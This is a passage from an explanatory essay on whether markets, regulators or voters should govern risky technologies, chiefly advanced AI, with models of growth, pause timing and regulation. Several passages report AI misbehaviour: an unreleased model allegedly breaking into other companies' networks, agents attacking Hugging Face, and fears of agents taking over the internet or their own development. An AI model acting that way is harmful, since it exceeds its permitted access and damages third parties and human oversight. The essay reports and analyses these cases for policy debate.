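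The 4.9 percent risk in the table is only coincidentally close to the 4.8 percent that the firm would accept for its launch. At the value of life in the launch example, a benefit would have to be worth about $175 trillion to justify a 4.9 percent risk. A firm that kept 2.2 percent of that benefit would earn almost $4 trillion and would accept a risk of up to 79 percent. A larger benefit raises both the firm's limit and society's, so it doesn't make the firm's judgment safer to rely on.

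### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones assumes that a society which gives up the AI is safe from extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that if a dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too. It concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk.

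The model in their earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), shows why. The hazard $\delta(A)$ depends on the level of technology $A$, which advances at speed $\dot A$. The total risk that humanity runs is

$$X=\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving for ever is $e^{-X}$. Going faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, after which the danger disappears. If this takes 50 years, the chance of extinction is 39 percent. At twice the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance falls to 22 percent. If society stopped halfway, it would face the 1 percent hazard every year until its luck ran out.

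If the danger never fades, extinction is certain at any speed, so going faster does no extra harm in the long run. The model gives no reason to expect the danger to fade, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one. They argue that richer people pay more for safety because their lives are worth more to them and another dollar of consumption is worth less. The danger may then rise for a time and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich.

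Clancy presents some evidence that people pay more for protection as they grow richer. Drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2 percent of American patents to more than 10 percent, and the yearly cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. Clancy thinks nobody knows whether spending on protection rises fast enough to keep up with new dangers.

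This result mainly concerns people in the distant future, because it is about the chance that humanity survives forever. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that faster technological progress may bring more risk each year but fewer dangerous years. People alive today could therefore face more danger so that later generations face less.

Some of the danger may come from the step to a new level of technology, however long society then stays there. If two experiments each have a 5 percent chance of ending the world, the total risk is 9.75 percent whether they take place this year or a century apart. Only cancelling an experiment would lower it. In a passage from the newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth adds to this part of the risk if the danger per year rises more than in proportion to the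 pace of experiments. For example, doubling the pace would halve the number of years, but if it also made each year four times as dangerous, the total risk would double.

Faster technological progress can also lead to human extinction if safety does not keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve over time, regardless of how fast technology advances, while technology makes each year more dangerous. Under some assumed numbers, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly and no chance if it speeds up. Laws and international agreements may well also improve at a pace that does not depend on technology.

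Their argument is strongest against halting progress in general. They acknowledge that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Their more hopeful results also assume a planner who makes sensible trade-offs between consumption and safety, which does not describe a lab that cuts its safety work to stay ahead of a rival.

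Holding back one technology need not make people poorer for long if a safer one can replace it. Clancy describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which fossil fuels start out cheaper than renewable energy, so inventors keep improving fossil fuels and the gap widens. A carbon tax and research subsidies can together reverse this, and the government can withdraw its support once renewable energy is cheaper. The change costs more the longer the government waits to start. Where no substitute exists, the safest choice may mean permanently slower growth.

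### A risky operation for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risk, makes a case for accepting a great deal of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he considers only people who are already alive. They will all die anyway, most within decades, unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

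In his simplest model, going ahead raises people's average remaining lifespan as long as the chance of annihilation is below 97 percent. Suppose people have 40 years left and a superintelligence could give them 1,400. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would give up.

This calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the limit would fall to about 83 percent. Bostrom includes such diminishing returns in his fuller models and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. But the argument depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has demonstrated, and on people being willing to risk the years they are fairly sure of.

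Even if people would accept a very high risk to get the technology, they should not necessarily go ahead at once. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the population. Someone who cares only about reaching the longer life should accept a year's delay if it improves the odds of a safe outcome by more than that proportion. If the risk today is 10 percent, a year of safety research has to bring it below about 9.3 percent to justify the delay. That requirement is modest, and it is stricter only for the old and the sick, who have the least time to wait.

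Bostrom similarly concludes that, for many settings of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to the point where the AI could be built and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

He does not claim that this settles the matter. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises the risk of extinction, but set it aside for length. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept much less risk than his models allow, because people not yet born gain nothing from a rush to save those now alive and would never be born if it led to extinction.

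### Thirteen percent of five years

The value of a pause thus depends on how much safer people can make the technology in that time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works this out for the 18-month takeoff in his model of the race, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. He now leaves out competition between labs and assumes that a regulator promises to keep the hazard from ever exceeding 4.9 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

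In the policy he proposes, the industry spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months, work that would have taken half of the available computing power takes only one-eighth after the wait. Safety research gets the rest until the takeoff ends. Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have had in the first two years, but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because most of it comes later.

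Customers lose this much if everyone survives. If a catastrophe would end the services, customers do better with the pause. It gives them a 92 percent chance of receiving the remaining 87 percent of the full five-year value, so they can expect about 80 percent. At full speed they can expect at most about 30 percent.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 5 percent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the same pause would cut it to about 0.3 percent, but customers who cared only about the services would prefer full speed. The case for the pause would then depend on the lives it saved, which Gan does not convert into services or money. On Hammitt's figures, a person with $60,000 would give up at least half of it to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, and this pause would remove a risk almost five times as large.

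All this depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan chooses his starting value to match a forecast by the AI Futures Project. At that value, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers have to halve the hazard almost six times. If they had all the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, so if research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. Gan's own policy works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes.

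Better evidence would reduce what customers lose from the pause. A regulator who knew that research was as productive as Gan assumes could shorten the first stage to seven and a half months and leave more computing power for customers. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8 percent. A slower takeoff increases the loss. If development takes 36 months at full speed, customers lose 43 percent of the five-year value because they wait four years for any service.

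Gan also tests when to pause, which bears on Bostrom's advice to wait until the technology is almost ready. In a simpler version with a single 12-month pause for safety research, starting immediately is best if early lessons still apply to later models, and it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research productivity instead triples as the models improve, and half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last, the best time to start is after about nine months. But this lowers the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. If a regulator waits, the hazard may also pass the limit before the pause begins.

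Slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's race model, capping capability research at 7.7 percent of computing power delayed the takeoff by a year. If safety research had no effect, the same cap would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live longer alongside dangerous models.

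## What is the case for deciding collectively which technologies to pursue?

In Gan's model, slowing down lowers the risk only if safety research works, so the choice of research matters as well as its pace. A tax or a liability rule leaves that choice to developers, but some critics want the public to make it. Market failure alone doesn't justify this, because a better price might fix the market. The critics argue that profit can steer researchers toward the wrong technologies, that nobody may put everyone at risk without asking them, and that some discoveries are too dangerous to judge after the fact.

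### When profit picks the wrong line of research

Inventors keep only a small part of the value of their work, so economists often recommend subsidies for research in general. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) argues that markets can also produce the wrong kind of innovation.

Suppose a company can develop one of two engines, which cost the same to design. The first would earn the company $4 billion and do $3 billion of harm to other people. The second would earn it $3 billion and do no harm. The company develops the first, although the second is worth three times as much to society. It would make the same choice if the government paid half the research costs of either engine.

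Research also follows profit margins. Acemoglu gives the example of the melanoma drug Yervoy, which went on sale at $120,000 for four doses and extends life by about four months. Prevention tends to earn lower margins, so companies invest too little in it. Acemoglu also suspects that the prestige of matching human abilities draws AI researchers towards automating jobs and away from building tools that would help workers.

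An early lead can then grow, because each advance makes the next one easier. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, describes how this happened with nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But the military put light-water reactors in submarines, which led private companies to adopt them for power stations, and the other designs fell behind.

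Acemoglu estimates how far the market's choices are from the best ones in three fields. The third column of the table gives the socially best ratio of the favoured technology to its alternative, as a percentage of the ratio the market produces.

| Field | What the market favours | Best ratio compared with the market's | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Automation over technology that makes workers more productive | 79–82% | About 1% |
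| Health care | Cures over prevention | 43–45% | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Energy | Fossil fuels over clean energy | 44–57% | 2–3% |

He calls these figures suggestive, and some of them change a lot under other assumptions. For example, the energy estimate counts only climate damage to the United States. If it counted damage to the whole world, the best policy would be to shut down fossil-fuel technology almost completely.

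Governments have often backed the wrong technologies, and Acemoglu accepts that companies are better at experimenting. He therefore concentrates on distortions that officials can measure without knowing which technology will succeed. For example, they can put a price on carbon without knowing how to design a battery. This is a good defence of collective decisions about carbon and profit margins, but a weaker one for a catastrophe that has never happened. To steer research away from such a catastrophe, officials would have to judge which line of work is dangerous, and that takes the technical knowledge Acemoglu hoped they could do without.

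Gans doubts that governments should always spread research over more paths. In his model, two technologies compete, either may be harmful, and people find out by using them. If each advance adds 10 to a technology's benefit and the harm is 15, a harmful technology leaves society 5 worse off after one advance, so people should abandon it. After two advances, it leaves society 5 better off, so they should keep it. Extra research on the leading technology can therefore protect society if that technology proves harmful, just as research on a substitute can. Gans also finds that making firms liable often works better than restricting them in advance.

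The calculation changes if the harm grows with the technology. If a second advance doubled both the benefit and the harm, the net loss would rise from 5 to 10. AI seems closer to this case, since a more capable system can also do more damage. Another weakness of liability is that no firm can pay for an extinction.

### Protective technology first

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom's answer to the problem of direction is differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. His example is enriching uranium with lasers. Better lasers might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but they could also let people make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy. He would discourage that research and encourage better ways to spot epidemics and secret weapons programmes. Leigh expects a market left to itself to do the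 reverse.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a similar idea under the name "d/acc". In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) says that Buterin puts more emphasis on aligning the market with protection, but that neither he nor Bostrom has worked out how to do it. One of Nielsen's suggestions is a danger tax on AI, similar to a carbon tax.

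It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) points out that a missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind one may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term "differential technological development", listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. A government that had followed this advice would have subsidised a technology that many people now want to ban.

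Nielsen's remedy is to have independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly review each classification. The principle is therefore a safer guide to choices that a government can revise, such as funding for disease detection, than to commitments that last for decades.

### A revolution nobody voted for

Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, uses what scientists, officials and enthusiasts had written about nanotechnology to create an imaginary television interview with a revolutionary. The man promises to feed the poor and heal the planet, but admits that tens of thousands of people will lose their jobs and that some may die. He says nobody elected his group because the public is not educated enough to make such decisions. Sparrow concludes that either the writers he drew on were exaggerating or their revolution should wait until a majority of citizens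 had agreed to it.

This objection differs from the one about externalities, because paying for a risk does not give anyone the right to impose it. An economist who counted only Americans would approve the $50 billion launch with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, because it was worth more to society than the risk cost Americans. The philosopher Hans Jonas would have rejected it, since he argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984) that people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity.

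Other writers apply the argument to technology in general. Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), compares major innovations to laws, since both can set the terms of public life for generations. Feenberg, in *Democratic Rationalization*, argues that corporate and military leaders, engineers and doctors have more control over cities, transport and working life than all government institutions together. He wants democracy to extend to the technical systems that these leaders and professionals run.

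Sparrow argues that buying a product doesn't count as agreeing to it, because customers choose only among the products on offer, and one Apple engineer has far more influence over a music player than the person who buys it. Users do sometimes change a technology after its release. Feenberg describes the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company designed for looking up information but that many people used mainly to chat anonymously with strangers. But users can change a technology in this way only if they survive its first version.

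Consent is a hard standard to apply. Requiring unanimity fails for the same reason as the private bargain over the launch, because one person could block the decision. Sparrow asks only for a majority, but then the minority bears a risk it refused. It is also unclear whose majority counts. Americans are about 4 percent of the people an extinction would kill, and a vote in Congress would not give the consent of the rest. The victims of a delay have not agreed to it either. If refusing a technology also carries a chance of extinction, Jonas's rule forbids both choices. Sunstein makes the same objection to the strong precautionary principle.

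A weaker principle survives these objections. A company that puts everyone at risk should need permission from a body that answers to as many of those people as possible. That body might well say yes. The principle covers only who should decide, so the body would still have to weigh the benefits against the danger.

### An urn with no way back

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

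His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and international cooperation. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

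Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists who discovered this in the 1930s would have had no good way to contain it, because they could not persuade colleagues to stop their research without explaining why, and the explanation would have spread the secret. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the consequences for themselves, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Neither a tax nor a lawsuit would deter them, and if each could destroy a city, civilisation could not last.

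Other black balls would need only ordinary self-interest to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. A tax could correct this, but only if governments imposed it almost everywhere in time.

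The hypothesis mainly affects when people have to decide. A government can wait for the first kettle fires before it regulates kettles, but with a black ball it has to act before the invention exists, and perhaps before the research that leads to it.

Deciding collectively is difficult because nobody knows in advance how dangerous a technology will be. Bostrom suggests that some technologies give clues, but experts can misread them. Nielsen gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they wrongly believed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. A public committee would have had to rely on the same physicists. The case for deciding in advance is therefore strongest where the danger is already visible, as with research that would make it easier to design a pandemic.

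Measures to protect against dangerous technologies can be dangerous too. Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. To guard against weapons that anyone could build, he considers a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Nielsen fears that such surveillance would lead to authoritarian rule. He hopes for methods that protect privacy by design, such as encrypted checks on orders for DNA, but says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system that way. Bostrom also proposes milder measures for particular risks, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

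### Would the technology arrive anyway?

None of these arguments matters if people have no real choice. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue that people have very little. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers can delay the stream but cannot stop it.

Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact also developed in similar ways. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett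 and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train the AI model GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

They also answer the usual counterexamples. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas served much the same purpose, and that one generation of restraint on human cloning proves little because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect restraint to fail whenever a technology quickly brings overwhelming economic or military gains.

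Nielsen accepts that some simple inventions may be nearly inevitable. But the number of possible designs grows so fast with complexity that people will build almost none of them, and ideas and institutions influence which ones they do build. A list of simultaneous inventions cannot refute this, because it includes only things that somebody invented. Feenberg gives the example of the bicycle, which began as two designs that competed for years, a fast one with a high front wheel and a safer one with equal wheels. The high-wheeler looks like a primitive stage only because the other design won and received all the later improvements.

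This reply shows that people choose among many possible technologies, but not that they can refuse a very profitable one, since most unbuilt technologies are ones that nobody wanted or thought of. A more useful question is whether a technology's profitability is fixed. Nielsen thinks that opponents of nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some promising types of reactor without banning them, by making them too expensive to develop. Feenberg describes how British factory owners in 1844 treated child labour as a requirement of their machines and warned that foreign competition would ruin them if working hours were limited. Parliament limited the hours anyway, and industry adapted.

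Competition between countries makes restraint harder, since no single parliament can change everyone's incentives. Sparrow calls this an ordinary political problem and wants stronger international institutions to solve it. Some technologies also depend on a few suppliers. Nielsen mentions ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China. Rivals might need a decade or more to catch up.

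Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This is a large concession because, as Bostrom points out, even if every possible technology will eventually exist, it matters whether the vaccine comes before the disease. In Gan's model, a year's delay for safety research removes most of the danger. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, likewise rejects total determinism and argues that differential development is achievable. A determinist can therefore oppose a permanent ban as futile and still consistently support a pause.

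### From a subsidy to a ban

The mildest form of collective decision is public funding, which supports some research without stopping any. It suits the argument about direction because it can help a neglected technology catch up. But it does not restrain a company that can finance dangerous work itself.

Assessment goes further by requiring developers to test their products and disclose the results, but they may still go ahead. The White House accord has similar terms, but they are voluntary.

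Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). But approval at release may come too late if some discoveries are too dangerous to make at all. An OpenAI model allegedly broke into other companies' networks while it was still unreleased.

Pacing limits how fast every developer may advance. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on the growth of AI capabilities. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Transformer reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's model. Amodei also describes politics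 as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares politics in the age of AI to Treebeard, the slow-talking walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Prohibition is the strongest form of collective decision about a technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the danger of an irreversible mistake, and the second addresses the demand for consent. Both conditions leave much undecided. AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger that a consensus might take decades, and the statement does not specify who would measure it.

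Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), a Reason magazine article, objects that the bill reaches too far. Any ban that has to work before the dangerous invention exists faces this problem, because it must rely on early signs that harmless systems may share. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026.

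### Who sets the pace?

The head of a leading AI company has asked for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for this because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

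He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the danger from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let the public deliberate.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this regardless of what its rivals decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and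 set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. On the scale above, these measures range from assessment to pacing. He rejects prohibition because he believes AI can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In a summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

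Karpf is right about penalties, and an evaluator who can only report a violation has much less power than a regulator who can stop it. The conflict of interest is also real, since a limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. But these are reasons to give the power to a public body, not to have no limit. Amodei's November outline asks for legislation, so the two men disagree more about how far to trust a company that helps write the law than about whether the law should set a pace.

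### What does the public want?

Surveys suggest that few Americans want AI to develop as fast as possible, though the wording of the questions matters. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation, while 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is "proven safe and controllable" or should never exist. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept the technology under those conditions and people who would never accept it, so it does not show how many want a permanent ban.

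The same year, a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found that 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. This is good evidence of support for regulation, but respondents who accept slower development in general might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment.

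Citizens' panels try to get past such first reactions by giving a small group time to question experts. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its eleven members recommended a global AI body that would include citizens, experts and governments, and a British system with citizens at the centre of decisions. Eleven people cannot consent on behalf of a country or the world, and they did not vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence. They asked for citizens to have a continuing part in governing AI, which a single referendum or ban would not provide.

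## Would governments and voters decide better than markets?

The People's Panel wanted citizens to share in decisions about AI, but politicians and officials would have to carry those decisions out. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to policy, which compares a real market with an ideal alternative and treats any shortfall as a reason for government to intervene. His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free enterprise invests too little in invention compared with an ideal. Demsetz wanted economists to compare only arrangements that people could have, such as a flawed market and a flawed government.

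### How good does a regulator have to be?

Suppose companies develop 100 technologies. Ninety-nine are safe and equally beneficial, and one would cause a catastrophe. The market releases all of them. A regulator may catch the dangerous one but will also block some safe ones by mistake. The table shows how harmful the catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of one safe technology, for the regulator to do better than the market.

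| Chance of blocking the dangerous technology | Share of safe technologies blocked | Regulator does better if the catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 22 times the benefit |
| 90% | 60% | 66 times |
| 30% | 20% | 66 times |
| 20% | 20% | 99 times |

The regulator in the last row does no better than chance. It helps only if the catastrophe would cost more than all the safe technologies together are worth.

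If the harm from a failure is only five times the benefit, the market does better than all four regulators. In the launch example, the harm from the deaths of all Americans would be about 1,500 times the benefit of the launch, so even a poor regulator could be worth having. But if only one technology in 10,000 were catastrophic, the threshold in the first row would rise to about 2,200. A government therefore does better to examine a few technologies that already look dangerous than to make every inventor ask for permission.

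### What can officials know?

AI companies have some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central board could gather. Their engineers may know which safeguard they added in a hurry and which test they skipped, while a regulator sees only a summary. Without that knowledge, the regulator is more likely both to approve a dangerous system and to block a safe one.

But Hayek's argument depends on prices that reward people for using what they know, and no price rewards them for using what they know about the risk of extinction. So a firm whose engineers report a weak safeguard may still have little reason to fix it.

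David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts this dilemma is real but argues that societies have often managed it.

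Governments and voters have done well when a new technology creates a familiar kind of danger. A car engine may be new, but chemists already understand its exhaust. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before requiring cleaner ones. The article warns that such late regulation counts as a success only if the environment can absorb the damage in the meantime without collapsing suddenly or being irreversibly harmed.

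Regulators can also build in precautions without predicting every accident. Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection, so one failure need not become a disaster, and there are few enough stations to supervise closely. The article describes their safety record as a success despite the accident at Chernobyl, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

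The article puts broad, poorly defined technological capabilities among the harder cases, which describes advanced AI. But supervision is easier because only a few companies train the most advanced models. Some rules also require little knowledge of how a catastrophe might happen. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct later. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. A speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's lets a regulator restrain a developer without seeing its private tests.

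### Why does prevention win few votes?

Tighter government controls on dangerous pathogens may prevent an outbreak. As Leigh points out, that kind of success is hard to show to voters, whereas they can easily see a government respond to a crisis. Despite repeated warnings from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks, many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests when Covid arrived in 2020.

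Politicians may also prefer optimistic estimates. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows how much fishing a stock can sustain, political pressure leads governments to assume a higher limit. The probability of extinction is far more uncertain than the size of a fish stock, so political pressure could bias estimates of it even more.

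Voters have little personal reason to correct these mistakes, because studying an issue takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result. Economists call this rational ignorance. Suppose a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and one candidate's policies would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10,000 to her. Given her small chance of deciding the election, her vote for the safer candidate is worth only a tenth of a cent to her, which is too little to justify spending an evening studying the issue.

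If she values each other American's life at even a thousandth of her own, her vote is worth about $340. But an evening's reading may raise her chance of choosing the safer candidate by only one percentage point, which would make the reading worth $3.40. So concern for others gives people a good reason to vote, but a weaker reason to study a difficult technical question.

Future people can neither vote nor trade, so their absence does not favour either institution. But people who care about them can do more with a vote than with a purchase. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), the economic historian Mokyr observes that customers can support a technology by buying it but cannot vote against other people's use of it. Voters can oppose that use by supporting a rule that binds every developer.

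### Who gains from regulation?

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company may gain more from a rule that keeps competitors out than from a subsidy. Stigler noted that the US civil aviation board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Safety rules can have the same effect. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.5 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million cannot afford to comply. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, warns that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" around established AI companies. It argues instead for standards that practitioners develop from experience.

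The effect of regulatory capture on catastrophic risk depends on how an industry uses its control of the regulator. Keeping newcomers out harms customers and deprives society of some safe technologies, but in some of the racing models, fewer competitors would take less risk. Weakening safety standards makes a catastrophe more likely, which is what the regulator was meant to prevent.

Established interests can also block a technology that would be good for society. Suppose a machine saves a million customers $10 each and costs 1,000 workers $5,000 each. The customers gain $10 million and the workers lose $5 million, so the customers could fully compensate the workers and still benefit. But Mokyr explains that direct compensation rarely happens, partly because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses. Each worker has 500 times as much at stake as each customer, and so has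 a much stronger reason to organise.

In a market, the machine will probably succeed. The workers will therefore try to move the decision to a court, a regulator or parliament. Mokyr represents this struggle with a weighted average:

$$G=\alpha G_M+\beta G_D+(1-\alpha-\beta)G_V$$

Here $G$ is society's rule for deciding whether to adopt a technology. $G_M$ is the market's decision, $G_D$ is an authorised body's decision, and $G_V$ is the result of a popular vote. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can represent the shares of cases that go to the market and to the authorised body. Interest groups compete over these weights as well as over individual technologies, because who decides may determine the result.

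Mokyr does not think all resistance is harmful. Some opponents accept that a technology must change but prefer an alternative that the market would not choose. People who bear a risk without compensation also need a way to take the decision out of the market, and they will use the same courts and parliaments as workers who want to stop a useful machine. Since both groups are likely to say they are protecting the public, a regulator has to examine the evidence of harm instead of judging a proposal by who supports it.

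### Which mistakes can people learn from?

A further objection is that officials who try to prevent every mistake also prevent people from learning. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society cannot discover what is safe if it forbids every trial until someone proves that no error will follow. Where dangers are hard to predict, he preferred resilience, the ability to notice a problem and recover from it.

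Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, applies similar reasoning to technology under the name "permissionless innovation". Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, quotes his definition, under which companies may experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Dotson objects that this puts too much faith in people's ability to adapt and protects entrepreneurs' choices from democratic control.

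Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, but it puts the burden of proof on the people at risk, who usually know less than the developer. His definition also assumes that the problem can be fixed later, which is true when a website loses its customers' data but not when a technology kills all its customers.

We cannot tell from past success whether this approach is safe. If each of 100 new technologies had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. The survivors could point to a long record of mistakes that people corrected, but they could do the same if the risk had been ten times as high, because only survivors can look back. Their record would be useful evidence of how well people recover from smaller errors, but it would include none that caused extinction.

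Trial and error can still work if a regulator keeps the trials small. An engineer can test a reactor's cooling system without melting its core, and a company can test a dangerous model on isolated computers. Wildavsky's argument strongly supports allowing such tests, but it supports releasing the technology only if people would probably survive the first serious failure.

### The state as inventor

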